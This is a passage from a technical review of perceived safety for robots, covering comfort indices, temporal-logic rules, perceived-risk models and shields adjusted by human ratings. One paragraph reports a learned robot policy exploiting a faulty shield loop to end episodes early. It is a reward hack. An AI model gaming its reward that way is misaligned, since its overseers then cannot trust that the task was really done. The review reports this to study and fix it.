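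The researchers tested this in a mock rescue at the University of Georgia. A wheeled robot drove along an 11-metre route to a casualty and carried them to an ambulance point. The 61 participants were 20 years old on average; 31 rode on the robot as casualties and 30 stood by the route as bystanders. The robot either drove itself at 0.3 or 0.75 metres per second, or an operator controlled it remotely at 0.5 without the participants knowing. Everyone experienced each of the three versions twice and answered questions after every run.

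During the experiment, ρ stayed at 1 for everyone. The researchers fitted each person's ρ afterwards and never used the index to control the robot. The study therefore cannot show whether a robot that adapts to each person's ρ would make people feel safer.

The fitted exponent ρ averaged 0.29 for the people carried and 0.97 for the bystanders. On a five-point scale, those carried rated the robot's approach lower on average (3.85) than bystanders did (4.29), although Pandey and colleagues take the lower exponent as a sign that those carried felt safer. Distance probably explains the conflict. The robot had to drive right up to a casualty, where b is close to zero, and only a low exponent turns such a small number into a middling rating. At b = 0.1, an exponent of 0.29 gives an index of 0.51, while 0.97 gives 0.11. A low ρ therefore means that someone found the robot safe considering how near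 it was, but she may still have felt less safe than a bystander three metres away.

With the fitted exponents, the index correlated with answers to a separate question about overall safety at 0.45 for bystanders and 0.51 for the people being carried. These correlations are moderate, and they come from the same people and runs used to fit the exponents. A stricter test would fit ρ on each person's first four runs and predict their ratings of the last two.

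Pandey and colleagues also looked for types of user, since a robot that recognised a new user's type could start with a suitable ρ. A clustering program sorted the people carried into groups of 13, 11, 3 and 3, with one person left over, and the bystanders into groups of 12, 7, 4, 4 and 2, also with one left over. They conclude that perceived safety falls into distinct profiles, but several of the groups have only two to four people and could easily result from chance gaps in a continuous range. The program also sorted people by their index, which depends on how the robot happened to move as well as on the person.

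The researchers had expected people to feel safer with repetition, but between the first and second run of each version, the average index of those carried fell from 0.88 to 0.83, while that of the bystanders stayed at 0.94. Pandey and colleagues report this as a fall in perceived safety. However, the same people's average rating of the approach rose from 3.58 to 4.11. Both results can be true, because if each person had a single ρ, as the fitting method implies, the index could fall only if the robot came closer or moved faster. The ratings are more direct evidence about feelings, and they suggest that those carried grew more comfortable, whereas a robot relying on the index would have estimated that they felt less safe.

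### Rules about what must always hold

The index grades single moments, but a designer may want a rule for a whole pass, such as staying out of everyone's personal zone. *Signal temporal logic* is a language for writing rules about quantities that change over time. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, use it to test automatic braking in a simulator, with the rule that two cars must never come within 2 metres of each other. The equivalent rule for the corridor robot is

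$$\square_{[0,T]}\,(d_t \ge 1.2)$$

The box means "always", here from the start of the pass to time T, and d_t is the distance in metres at time t. A diamond, ◇, means "eventually", that is, at least once during the interval. Another symbol means "until". Designers can combine rules with "and", "or" and "not".

A *robustness score* measures the margin by which a rollout keeps or breaks a rule. Suppose the robot must always stay at least 1.2 metres from a person, and its distance, measured once a second, is 2.6, 1.9, 1.4, 1.1, 1.5 and 2.3 metres. Subtracting 1.2 gives margins of 1.4, 0.7, 0.2, −0.1, 0.3 and 1.1 metres. The score of an "always" rule is the smallest margin, in this case −0.1, so the robot broke the rule by 10 centimetres. A score of 0.1 would mean it kept the rule with 10 centimetres to spare. The score of an "eventually" rule is the largest margin. Two rules joined by "and"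 take the lower of their scores, and "not" reverses the sign.

Nested rules can express more delicate requirements. People may tolerate a brief close pass and object only when a robot lingers, which suggests a rule such as

$$\square_{[0,3]}\,\Diamond_{[0,2]}\,(d_t \ge 1.2)$$

The formula means that from any moment in the first three seconds, the robot must be at least 1.2 metres away at some point within the next two seconds. For the same pass, the largest margins in the four two-second windows are 1.4, 0.7, 0.3 and 1.1. The smallest is 0.3, so the robot keeps this rule comfortably, although it broke the simpler one.

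Taking the minimum discards most of the rollout. A robot that trailed someone at 1.1 metres for the whole corridor would also score −0.1 on the simple rule, though the person would probably mind that more than one close moment. Innes and Ramamoorthy mention alternative scores that replace the minimum with averages or smooth approximations. These need careful design, because a plain average of the six margins is +0.6 and would hide the violation. If a rule combines distance with speed, the minimum also compares metres with metres per second, so rescaling one of them can change which part of the rule determines the score.

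Training can also use robustness scores directly. In *Socially Acceptable Bipedal Navigation*, Shamsah and Zhao (2023) penalised a path-planning network for negative scores, but their rules limited a walking robot's speed and turning, not its distance from people.

Temporal logic works well for recording a hazard that somebody has explained. If the office worker points out that people come through the closed door without looking, an engineer can write a formula that requires the robot to stay below 0.3 metres per second whenever it is within 2 metres of the door. Nobody has to rate rollouts to produce this rule. When nobody can state the rule, a program may be able to infer it from examples.

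### Inferring rules from encounters

In *Uncertainty-Aware Signal Temporal Logic Inference*, Baharisangari, Gaglione and colleagues (2021) give a program recorded trajectories labeled desired or undesired. The program must find a formula that every desired trajectory satisfies and every undesired one violates. The formula must also stay below a set length, since a long enough formula could describe each recording in turn.

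In the simplest case, the designer fixes the form "always at least c metres away" and the program searches for c. Suppose raters called three passes safe, with closest distances of 1.3, 1.6 and 2 metres, and two passes unsafe, with closest distances of 0.7 and 0.9 metres. Any c between 0.9 and 1.3 separates the two groups, and 1.1 leaves the widest margin, 20 centimetres on either side. If another rater then calls a pass at 0.8 metres safe, no value of c fits all the labels. Baharisangari and colleagues deal with such overlaps by choosing the formula with the largest worst-case robustness margin. They also allow for imprecise measurements by replacing each trajectory with a band of possible trajectories, all of which the formula must classify correctly.

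In *Formalizing Trajectories in Human-Robot Encounters via Probabilistic STL Inference* (2021), Linard, Torre and colleagues, the Stockholm researchers who used the game of chicken, inferred formulas from encounters between people and a robot. In their online experiment, 50 people steered a walking figure towards a flag while a humanoid robot came straight at the figure. The researchers removed collisions and outliers, and the program learned only from the remaining 814 walks. It grouped the walkers' positions at each tenth of a second into clusters, then merged similar clusters from neighbouring moments into regions. The resulting formula requires a walker to pass through a series of typical regions, including one to the left or one to the right of the robot's path between 5.1 and 5.5 seconds after the start.

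The researchers could make the regions tighter or looser. They then checked how many of the collision-free walks satisfied the formula and how many of the 127 collisions violated it.

| Regions | Collision-free walks accepted | Collisions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Loose | 85% | 65% |
| Medium | 61% | 84% |
| Tight | 32% | 93% |

On walks that the program had not learned from, the formula accepted 56% of the good ones and rejected 82% of the collisions. Linard and colleagues call the results encouraging because they want to use the formula to generate paths that resemble people's. It would be a poor safety limit, because it forbids almost half of the harmless walks and still allows nearly one collision in five. It makes these errors because it describes where walkers usually were and contains nothing about contact, whereas a one-line rule against touching the robot would reject every collision.

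A year later, the group repeated the game in *Inference of Multi-Class STL Specifications for Multi-Label Human-Robot Encounters* (Linard, Torre and colleagues, 2022). Depending on the trial, they told the 50 participants that they were carrying something fragile, taking a walk or in a hurry, and adjusted the points for arriving quickly or avoiding a collision to match. After removing outliers, the researchers had 842 walks, and they put the 199 that ended in a collision in a separate class. When two people with different instructions walked almost the same path, the walk received both labels.

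This time the program built a decision tree. Each test in the tree checked whether the walker was inside a particular rectangle of floor at least once, the whole time or never during a particular period. At each branch, the program picked the test that best separated the labels, divided the walks by the result and repeated the process on each group. The formula for a label joins the tests along each route to that label with "and", and joins the different routes with "or".

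On walks not used for training, the overlap between predicted and true labels was about 0.56, where 1 is perfect. A neural network scored 0.19, but it was a weak baseline, scoring 0.002 in one of the five rounds of testing. *Learning Optimal Signal Temporal Logic Decision Trees for Classification* (2024) reports higher classification rates than earlier methods by optimising the whole tree at once.

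When Linard and colleagues trained the tree on all the data, it recognised 198 of the 199 collisions. But of the 168 walks labelled only "fragile", it classified 67 correctly and 94 as ordinary walks. People who had a reason to be careful often walked like people who had none, so their paths were poor evidence of their concern for safety.

The labels record what participants were told to care about and whether they hit the robot. Nobody rated how safe an encounter felt, and the formulas do not predict impressions or accidents. The same program could learn from safety ratings, and its output would be easier to check than a neural network. If it inferred that raters dislike the robot being in a certain rectangle of floor, the designer could inspect that spot and see that it is by a door. But the program can learn only from what raters notice, so it would miss hazards they cannot see, such as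 a broken scanner.

### Models of perceived risk in traffic

When many ratings are available, researchers can rely more on a neural network. The largest such study is *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025). Its 2,164 participants watched online videos of 105 scripted motorway events, shown from inside an automated car. In each event, a car ahead braked hard, another car merged and then braked, a car moved over from the next lane, or the automated car itself merged. The researchers cut each video into six-second clips and had participants rate the most dangerous moment of each clip from 0 to 10. This produced 141,628 usable ratings.

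A rating of the worst moment does not show when that moment came or how long the danger seemed to last. To estimate how perceived risk changed over time, He and colleagues assumed that it rises quickly and fades slowly after each scripted manoeuvre, such as a car starting to brake. They took the shape of the rise and fall from a separate simulator study, in which 25 people reported risk continuously on a handset. A program then adjusted the height of each rise so that the peak within each clip matched its rating.

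The researchers checked the method on nine simulator events that they had not used to set the shapes. The reconstructed curves had a root-mean-square difference of 0.29 points from the continuous reports and a mean correlation with them of 0.72. All nine events involved a car that merged and braked, so the method has not been checked directly on the other three kinds of event.

The network takes in 36 numbers about the cars' motion, including gaps, relative speeds and how hard the automated car would have to brake to avoid a collision. It outputs the height of the curve at that instant. On events outside its training data, the average error was 0.51 points and the correlation between predicted and reconstructed curves was 0.81. Two models built on physical reasoning had larger errors, 1.62 and 2.12, even after the researchers adjusted them to the same training data. The better one, from *A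 new computational perceived risk model for automated vehicles*, bases perceived risk on how difficult a collision would be to avoid.

The half-point error is measured against a smooth curve that He and colleagues constructed for viewers as a group, so the error for one passenger's own ratings would probably be larger. The researchers also removed sets of ratings that did not fit the group's pattern for an event. This excludes ratings from people who clicked at random, but it could also exclude those of a viewer who noticed a danger that everyone else missed.

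The curves show a weakness in scores that keep only the worst moment. In one clip, the automated car followed another too closely throughout. In a second, the car ahead braked suddenly. The two curves peaked at similar values, 5.41 and 5.11, but their averages were 5.41 and 2.78. Training a policy only to lower the peaks would do little to discourage tailgating.

He and colleagues also analysed which inputs drove the network's predictions. At medium levels of risk, signs of conflict such as closing speed and the need to brake accounted for 58% of the influence when risk was rising, compared with 43% when it was steady. When risk was falling, gaps and speeds mattered more. These results describe the network, and people may weigh the cues differently. If people's weighting shifts as the network's does, an index that gives distance and closing speed fixed weights throughout an encounter will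 misjudge either the approach or the recovery.

The model predicts impressions, and He and colleagues did not compare the ratings with objective risk. They caution that the levels may differ for people actually sitting in a car.

*Predicting Driver's Perceived Risk* (Huang, Yang and Hu, 2025) used far fewer participants, but it used recordings of real traffic. Twenty licensed drivers watched 113 clips, 74 minutes in total, on three screens. They rated the current risk by holding down a key from 1 (none) to 5 (high), and changed keys as the situation changed.

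Their model first applies a formula to each of up to 40 nearby vehicles and pedestrians. The formula predicts whether the other road user will enter a rectangle around the car within four seconds, given their present movements. If so, it assigns a risk based on speed, distance, time until entry and direction from the driver. A neural network then takes one second of these risks, together with the car's own motion and the road type, and outputs a rating. The rating has four levels because the researchers merged levels 4 and 5, which drivers hardly used.

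The weight for direction shows why a model of perceived safety can be a poor guide to accidents. Huang and colleagues give full weight to anything within 30 degrees of straight ahead and much less to things beside or behind the driver, because drivers rarely look there. This should make the ratings easier to predict. But it also means that a cyclist coming up alongside the car adds little to the score, even though being out of view doesn't make the cyclist any safer.

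Huang and colleagues report that the model predicts 87.91% of ratings correctly. They gave a moment a true label only if enough drivers agreed on it, with the required share ranging from 90% for "no risk" down to 60% for "risk". Only 775 of about 4,400 moments met this standard. The test set contained 218 of them, of which just 6 were labelled "risk". To balance the levels, the researchers generated artificial examples until each level had 184, so nearly all the "risk" cases in the test were synthetic.

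A network with ordinary training was right on 67.79% of the original test data, before the selection by agreement. Huang and colleagues credit their training method with the improvement of 20 percentage points, but the two figures come from different test sets, and the second excluded the moments on which drivers disagreed. A fairer comparison used the same selected data and training with other formulas as input. With inverse time to collision, the network was right about 65% of the time, against 88% with the new formula. The new formula therefore seems to help predict impressions when drivers agree. It remains unclear how well the model does when they disagree, which was most of the time, and the study did not test whether high scores precede accidents.

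### Risk fields from videos of careful handling

A model can also learn perceived risk from watching how people handle objects, without asking them for ratings. Chen, Dominguez-Kuhne and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields*, apply this to robot arms that move objects around a table. Their model takes a camera image and the name of the object in the robot's grip, and outputs a *risk field*, which is a risk value for every pixel of the image. If the robot is holding a cup of water, the pixels that show a laptop should get higher values than those that show a cereal box.

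The method combines two sources. Seven videos, each between 30 seconds and two minutes long, show a person moving one object safely around another, and a program measures the distances between the objects. Separately, a language model rated about 60,000 pairs of household objects from 1 (unsafe) to 5 (safe) and gave a reason for each, such as spillage or fire. Chen and colleagues multiply the two to get a quantity they call *viability*:

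$$v(d, \varphi) = P(D < d \mid \text{safe}, \varphi)\; P(\text{safe} \mid \varphi)$$

Here φ is the pair of objects and D is the distance between them. The first factor comes from the videos and the second from the language model. Suppose people carrying a cup safely were within 20 centimetres of a laptop 5% of the time and within 50 centimetres 80% of the time. Suppose also that the language model gives a 0.3 chance that a cup and a laptop are safe together. Viability is then 0.015 at 20 centimetres and 0.24 at 50. Risk is 1 minus viability, or another function that falls as viability rises. In practice, the second factor also increases with distance, because otherwise a pair the language model rated "unsafe" would be forbidden at any distance.

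The formula comes from Bayes' rule but leaves out the denominator, which is how often the two objects are within distance d of each other overall, whether safely or not. Estimating it would take examples of unsafe handling, which Chen and colleagues wanted to avoid, so they assume it is the same for every pair of objects and drop it. The remaining score can rank situations by risk, but it is not the probability of an accident, so a designer could not use it to check that the robot causes fewer than one spill in a thousand runs.

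The researchers compared the ranking with people's judgement. Seventeen people ranked five videos of a moving cup in each of two scenes, and in both scenes the risk field ranked the same videos least and most risky as the participants did. The results from two general-purpose models that interpret images, ChatGPT 5 and Gemini 3, often did not match the participants' judgement. However, these models had less information, since they received only the first and last frame of each video while the risk field used 20.

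In a second test, a conventional path planner used the field to keep a robot arm away from risky objects in 16 tasks. Fourteen people ranked its paths against those of two policies trained on demonstrations and those of a person steering the arm by remote control. In 224 comparisons, they ranked the risk field's path first 134 times, the operator's 62 times, and the two trained policies' 14 and 13 times. When second places are counted too, the field's lead over the operator is only 196 to 191.

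Both tests concern impressions of risk. The language model's ratings reflect some knowledge of real hazards, such as what water does to electronics, so the field might also reduce accidents. To find out, Chen and colleagues would have to count spills and breakages, with and without the field, over many more than 16 tasks.

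## Shields adjusted by human ratings

Linard's slides raise two ways to connect a formula for perceived safety to a robot's actions, through the reward or through a shield. If the formula is part of the reward, a close pass lowers the corridor robot's reward, but the robot will still pass closely when that saves enough time. A shield removes the close pass from the available actions, however much time it would save. Marta, Pek and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Feedback Shield Synthesis for Perceived Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, chose the shield and used people's ratings to decide how strict it should be.

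### How a shield works

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) brought shields into reinforcement learning. According to Utrecht University's *Lecture 4*, an engineer builds such a shield from a safety rule in temporal logic and a simplified model of the agent's world. The shield uses the model to look several steps ahead and blocks actions that would make a later violation unavoidable. It has to look ahead because a robot cannot stop instantly. The corridor robot, for example, needs 28 centimetres to brake from 0.75 metres per second. If it must stay 1.2 metres from people and the shield starts braking at that distance, the robot breaks the rule every time it drives towards someone.

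Some shields remove unsafe actions before the policy chooses. Others check the policy's choice and replace it if necessary, without needing access to the policy's inner workings. Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the STARs*, point out that an engineer can then change the rule such a shield enforces by recomputing the shield, often with much less computing power than retraining the policy.

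A policy trained without its shield may perform poorly when the shield interrupts it. *Transforming a Quadruped into a Guide Robot for the Visually Impaired* (2023) tested this on a simulated robot guide dog. Switching on the shield reduced collisions. When the sensors were noisy, the policy worked better with the shield if it had been trained under a mild version of it.

A shield's protection is also limited by the accuracy of its model. A talk at the programming conference ECOOP (2026) calls an accurate model of the environment the method's central assumption. The corridor robot's shield gets its distances from the robot's scanner, so if the scanner misses people who crouch, the shield lets the robot drive on.

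### The cost of assuming the worst

The model must assume something about what people will do. The most cautious assumption is that they may do anything, including run at the robot. Suppose the shield must prevent all contact while the robot is moving, and people can run at 3 metres per second. The robot needs 0.75 seconds to stop, and in that time a runner covers 2.25 metres and the robot 0.28. The shield therefore has to brake whenever someone ahead is within about 2.5 metres. In a corridor 2 metres wide, the robot would never drive past anybody. Marta and colleagues make this objection to formal verification methods, which they say keep the agent safe at all times but usually restrict it too much because they treat its surroundings as an adversary.

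One remedy is to make a more realistic assumption about drivers. *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding* (Inala, Ma and colleagues, 2021) assumes that they may do as they like but will brake when necessary to avoid a crash. The designer specifies a backup action for the robot car, such as braking in a straight line, and a set of backup actions for the human driver, such as braking at some minimum rate while steering a little. Before each step, the shield computes every position the two cars could reach if the robot took its controller's proposed action and both cars then switched to their backup actions. If none of these positions involves a collision and both cars end at a standstill, the robot takes the proposed action. Otherwise it brakes. The calculation is conservative, so the shield sometimes blocks safe actions.

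The same assumption would reduce the required gap in the corridor from 2.5 metres to about 0.6. If people walk at 1.4 metres per second and can be relied on to stop within half a second, they travel another 0.35 metres, and the robot travels 0.28.

The guarantee holds only for people who behave as assumed. Inala and colleagues combined their shield with a reckless controller that ignored other drivers, and tested it in simulated merging, crossing and left-turn tasks. With simulated drivers, the shielded robot never crashed and reached its goal almost as fast as without the shield. With 18 real people steering by keyboard, some runs were unsafe. A conventional controller designed to avoid collisions was somewhat safer but much slower. This was a hard test, because the researchers had made the shield as permissive as the simulated drivers allowed and had encouraged the participants to race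 the robot. They suggest more cautious settings, tuned to data from real drivers.

Engineers can also let a shield accept a small risk. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) starts with a shield that allows only the safest choices. A program then considers other choices, for example from a log of past runs, and adds each one only if the shield as a whole stays within a limit on the probability of harm. Whether a choice is acceptable can therefore depend on what else the shield allows. In a small example with a limit of 0.5, the program can add one risky choice but not the next, because the two together would allow a policy that is certain to end in harm.

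### Letting people set the distance

Marta and colleagues use human ratings to adjust the strictness of the shield, which is a number θ (theta). For their mobile robot, θ is the minimum distance from people. In the *inner loop*, the policy trains while the shield blocks actions that would bring the robot closer than θ. In the *outer loop*, people watch rollouts of the trained policy and rate them, and a program uses the ratings to update θ. The policy then trains under the new shield, and the process repeats until θ settles.

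The update rule appears in a lecture by one of the method's developers, Pek (2022), in *Correcting learned robot policies with human feedback*. The program keeps two normal distributions. One is its belief about the right value of θ, with mean μ_θ and variance σ_θ². The other describes what raters seem to want and starts from a guess, μ_h. Raters pick from a set of options H that runs from "very unsafe" through "fine" to "very safe". The program translates each rating g into a value of θ:

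$$\text{map}(g) = \begin{cases} \mu_h - \frac{|H|}{2}\,w & \text{if } g \text{ is "very unsafe"} \\ \mu_h & \text{if } g \text{ is "fine"} \\ \mu_h + \frac{|H|}{2}\,w & \text{if } g \text{ is "very safe"} \end{cases}$$

Here |H| is the number of options and w sets the size of a step. The remaining options fall in between.

These signs suit Pek's first example, a lunar lander, where θ is the maximum power the main engine may use. A "very unsafe" rating lowers θ, which restricts the lander more. If θ is a minimum distance, the designer has to swap the plus and minus signs, because a larger θ is more restrictive. With five options, a step of 0.2 and a guess of 0.8 metres, "very unsafe" should then give 1.3 metres and "very safe" 0.3 metres. Without the swap, each "unsafe" rating would bring the robot closer, which would lead to more such ratings.

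Next, the program computes the mean and variance of the translated ratings. It never lets the variance fall below a set minimum, since otherwise a few identical ratings would look like certainty. It then draws n samples from a normal distribution with this mean and variance, and combines them with its belief about θ using Bayes' rule:

$$\hat\sigma_\theta^2 = \frac{1}{\dfrac{n}{\sigma^2} + \dfrac{1}{\sigma_\theta^2}}, \qquad \hat\mu_\theta = \hat\sigma_\theta^2\left(\frac{\mu_\theta}{\sigma_\theta^2} + \frac{n\bar{x}}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

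The hats mark the updated values, x̄ is the mean of the samples and σ² is their variance. The new mean is a weighted average of the old mean and x̄, with more weight on whichever is more precise.

Suppose the program's estimate of the distance people want has a mean of 0.8 metres and a variance of 0.04, and that four new samples have a mean of 1.2 metres and a variance of 0.16. The weight of the old estimate is 1/0.04 = 25, and the weight of the samples is 4/0.16, also 25. The new variance is 1/(25 + 25) = 0.02, and the new mean is 0.02 × (25 × 0.8 + 25 × 1.2) = 1.0 metre, halfway between the two means. The robot then trains again with a minimum distance of 1 metre.

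The loops stop when the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new beliefs, a measure of how much the two distributions differ, is small enough. In this example it is 0.60. If the next round brought four more samples with the same mean and variance, θ would rise only to 1.07 metres and the divergence would fall to 0.15.

### What the update rule takes for granted

The rule targets a rating of "fine". If someone feels very safe with the robot 1.5 metres away, the next version comes closer, and the distance keeps shrinking until people no longer rate it above "fine". This is deliberate, since Marta and colleagues want policies with a desired level of conservativeness, and a robot that gives everyone far more room than they need wastes time. Adjusting the distance this way is sensible for comfort but dangerous for hazards that raters cannot see, such as a broken scanner.

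Each round of ratings also narrows the program's belief, even when the ratings contradict it. In the example, the variance halves even though the samples lie two standard deviations above the old mean. After twenty such rounds, another round moves the belief less than 5% of the way to the ratings. The divergence can then be small even though raters still want a change, and a robot would be slow to adjust after the people around it had got used to it.

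In the formula, n is the number of samples the program draws, which the designer can choose freely. With 100 samples instead of four, θ in the first round would jump to 1.18 metres and its standard deviation would shrink to 4 centimetres instead of 14, even though nobody had given another rating. Tying n to the number of raters would avoid this false precision.

The average preferred distance may be the wrong setting for a shield, even if the estimate is correct. If the variance of 0.16 reflects real differences between people, a shield set at the average of 1.2 metres gives half of them less room than they want, and satisfying nine in ten would take about 1.7 metres.

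Finally, the program can respond to a complaint only by changing θ. If raters call the robot "unsafe" because it moves too fast or turns too late, the next version will pass at the same speed, only further away. Asking raters what bothered them would show whether the shield has the right parameter.

### A lunar lander and a robot among people

Pek first tested the method on Lunar Lander, a standard benchmark in which an agent lands a spacecraft. Pek simulated the raters and defined "safe" as not using the main engine above 85%. θ converged to the best value, and the agent learned better than it did without a shield. When Pek replaced 10%, 30% or 50% of the feedback with random answers, the method still converged but needed more episodes.

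Random errors are the easiest kind to overcome. If the random answers are spread evenly over the scale, they average out at "fine", so making half of the feedback random halves the average change in θ without altering its direction. Errors that raters share do not average out. If everyone overestimates the robot's brakes, their ratings will agree and θ will quickly converge to a distance that is too small. The simulated raters had no feelings about the spacecraft, so this test shows that the algorithm can find a known value from noisy answers but cannot show that people feel safe with the result.

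Marta and colleagues ran two user studies with a simulated robot that had to reach its goals without running into people. They report that the method converged to policies that people perceived as safe, and that it can collect feedback on several policies at once. This is useful because each change to θ requires retraining the policy, and a rater can judge several versions in one session.

*A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* counts this work among the field's few larger studies, those with at least 25 participants, but notes that the participants in these studies were not representative of the people who would use the robots. The raters also judged the robot in a computer simulation. In the virtual-reality experiment by Agrawal and colleagues, people found a robot more disturbing from the viewpoint of the nearest pedestrian than from overhead.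 A distance based on ratings from people watching a screen may therefore be too short for people standing in the corridor.

In a demanding test of the final policy, new raters would meet the robot in person and compare the policy with versions that keep a fixed distance of, say, 0.8 or 1.2 metres, without knowing which is which. If they liked a fixed distance just as well, the outer loop would not be worth the effort.

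### When people are content with too little

Marta and colleagues propose perceived safety as an alternative to worst-case guarantees. Suppose raters are happy with a robot that passes at 0.5 metres. A shield set to that distance will reliably keep the robot that far from people who stand still or walk straight on, as long as the scanner works. But if someone steps sideways into the robot's path at 1 metre per second, they will reach the robot after half a second. Even if it starts braking immediately, it will still be moving at 0.25 metres per second when they do. With a gap of 0.8 metres, it would stop just in time. If the scanner takes 0.3 seconds to detect the person, the gap has to be 1.05 metres.

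The raters cannot see the scanner's delay or the strength of the brakes, and they are unlikely to see anyone step sideways in a few rollouts. Their ratings therefore contain almost no information about whether 0.5 metres is enough. If it isn't, something else has to provide the remaining protection, such as a collision penalty in the reward, but the time saved by passing closely can outweigh that penalty.

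Worst-case shields restrict the robot heavily because they assume that people might run at it. That is still a fair complaint, but it does not follow that opinions should replace the shields. Inala and colleagues instead assume that people brake when they have to, which restricts the robot less. This assumption is still about physical behaviour, so researchers can test it by watching what pedestrians do.

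Ratings are the right evidence for comfort, but a shield may be too rigid a way to enforce them. In a corridor 2 metres wide, a robot and a person who are each half a metre wide can pass with a gap of at most 1 metre. Once the minimum gap θ reaches 1.2 metres, the robot cannot pass anyone there, although most people would probably prefer a second of slight discomfort to a blocked corridor. If comfort were part of the reward instead, the robot could keep 1.2 metres where there is room and pass closer where there isn't. A designer who wants to keep the two-loop method can set a fixed minimum from the braking distance and let ratings increase the gap but never reduce it below that minimum. Designers can also combine a shield with a cost limit for each user.

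Anand and colleagues built a shield with a similar division, though its adjustable part concerns the task instead of comfort. Their shield changes the probabilities with which a policy picks its actions. It sets the probability of unsafe actions to zero and raises the probability of actions that the robot needs for a required goal, such as eventually delivering a parcel. The longer the robot puts off these needed actions, the more the shield raises their probability. A parameter γ (gamma) controls how fast this probability rises, and an engineer can change it while the robot is running. The probability of unsafe actions stays at zero for every value of γ. This work didn't use human ratings, but a designer could let users adjust γ without letting them make unsafe actions possible.

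The ban requires a reliable model, which is hard to get when positions and speeds vary continuously. In the 2025 thesis, Marta notes that most earlier safety research dealt with discrete states and actions, and extends shields based on human feedback to continuous settings such as moving among people. Anand's team could not compute a provably correct shield for their lunar lander, which has eight continuous variables, so they used a crude grid of positions that did not guarantee safety. With a well-chosen γ, the craft landed quickly and safely on the pad in 87% of 200 simulated runs.

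*CarryOn* (2026) also keeps personal preferences separate from the shield, in a system for household robots. The robot remembers what its user wants, and refuses a task that turns out to involve meat if the user is vegetarian. A separate shield checks the geometry of each movement for unsafe contact. In simulated tasks with one robot-control model, the violation rate was 17.2%, compared with 42.0% under a rival shield. The share of tasks completed without a violation rose only from 12.3% to 14.8%, so in most cases where a violation was avoided, the robot seems to have failed the task anyway.

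### Repairs by people without training

A program can learn from ratings that something is wrong, but not what to do about it. In *Correct Me If I'm Wrong*, van Waveren, Pek and colleagues (2022) asked people for solutions. Their robot learns a household task in one kitchen and then fails in another that differs in some way. It sends people a picture of the kitchen and a list of its actions, and asks how it could avoid the failure in future. An answer can become a shield that forbids an action, swaps one item for another, or replaces an action with different ones. The robot then retrains under the new shield.

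For a forbidden action, the shield reduces the set of actions A to

$$A_{\text{allowed}}(s) = \{a \in A \mid \delta(s, a) \in S_{\text{desired}}\}$$

where δ(s, a) is the state that follows when the robot takes action a in state s, and S_desired contains every state that does not count as a failure. If the robot is next to a carpet on which it gets stuck, the shield removes the step onto the carpet and leaves the other moves available.

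The researchers tried one task of each kind in a simulated kitchen. In an online study, 28 people with little or no programming experience explained the failures and proposed rules in their own words.

| Task | Failure | Correct repair | Understood the failure | Proposed a correct rule | Training with the correct shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | No sliced tomato | Chop a whole tomato | 79% | 71% | 30% faster than without it |
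| Cake | No wheat flour | Use almond flour | 71% | 61% | 104 episodes; not learned reliably without it, even in 500 |
| Coffee | Robot stuck on a carpet | Never step on carpet | 82% | 61% | 24 episodes; not learned without it |

On average, 77% of participants understood a failure and about 64% proposed a correct rule. Van Waveren and colleagues give the second figure as 67% in their discussion, which does not match their results for the three tasks. Many participants had the right idea but could not express it with visual programming blocks, so plain language worked better.

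In the coffee task, the researchers also compared the shield with a reward penalty. Subtracting a point for each step onto the carpet solved the problem too, but training took 25% more episodes and was less stable. An expert also had to add the penalty by hand, while anyone could provide the rule about carpets.

Wrong answers caused worse problems than slow learning. For each task, van Waveren and colleagues built a shield from an incorrect answer. In the salad task, the incorrect answer was to fetch a plate and then a tomato slice. There was no tomato slice, so the shield's correction triggered the shield again, in an endless loop. The robot learned to trigger the loop because doing so ended the episode after a single step, fewer than it would need to look for a solution. A large penalty for corrections stopped this.

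The participant's incorrect shield in the coffee task appeared to work. It made the robot move one tile down, one right and one up whenever it was about to step on the carpet. In this kitchen, two rounds of these moves took the robot to the delivery point. Training converged faster than with the correct shield, and the robot earned a higher reward. In a larger kitchen, the same moves might take the robot further from its goal. The participant had seen only one kitchen, and the reward did not show whether the rule would work elsewhere. The researchers suggest testing each new shield on a range of scenarios before relying on it.

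They also tested whether a program could filter out bad answers by grouping those with similar wording. It put 52 of the 55 correct answers and 18 of the 29 incorrect ones in the right groups. Of the 63 answers it grouped as correct, 11 were wrong, or about one in six, which would be too many for a robot that installs shields without a human check.

Even so, a proposed repair is easier to check than a rating. An engineer can put the robot on the carpet and see whether it gets stuck. The office worker's warning about the door can be checked in the same way, and if she is right, it should outweigh the ratings of ten people who haven't noticed the door. Averaging makes sense for preferred distances but not for advice like "chop a tomato" and "fetch a plate".

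This method is limited because the robot asks for help only after it detects a failure. A hospital robot that frightens a nurse but completes its delivery would not ask for help, and a blind spot in its scanner causes no failure until the robot hits something. The failures in the kitchen were also failures to finish a task, and none of them hurt anyone. *Increasing Transparency of Reinforcement Learning using Shielding for Human Preferences and Explanations* (2023) adds that more research is needed on how users perceive robots repaired in this way.

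People who watch recordings of a robot can flag dangerous behaviour before the robot fails. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a program that learns from these flags which states are suspicious. A statistical method called conformal prediction makes the region of suspicious states large enough to miss at most a chosen share ε (epsilon) of future errors. When the robot enters this region, it steers back towards a path that was safe in the past. If the original policy makes an error on 20% of runs and ε is 0.1, about 2% of runs should still contain an error.

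In simulation, with 500 runs for each value of ε, the error rate came close to this prediction. Other ways of changing the policy barely reduced errors as ε decreased, probably because they took the robot into situations unlike those in its data. The researchers also used people's feedback on videos to make a real quadcopter fly more cautiously. Unlike the two-loop method, this approach has a target error rate that an engineer can check. But when people supply the flags, only what they flag counts as an error, so the 2% does not include dangers that the video does not show.

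## Learning safety costs from human labels

Sometimes a designer can write neither the rule that a shield needs nor the cost function that a cost limit needs. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, give the example of a self-driving car. Its reward can simply be travel time, but it is hard to write a cost that covers every aggressive lane change and risky overtake. Such a cost is also slow to compute, because it has to account for every nearby vehicle and pedestrian. Instead, they have a rater label some rollouts safe or unsafe, train a model to predict the labels, and use its predictions as the cost c for the rollouts the rater didn't label.

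### Which moment was at fault?

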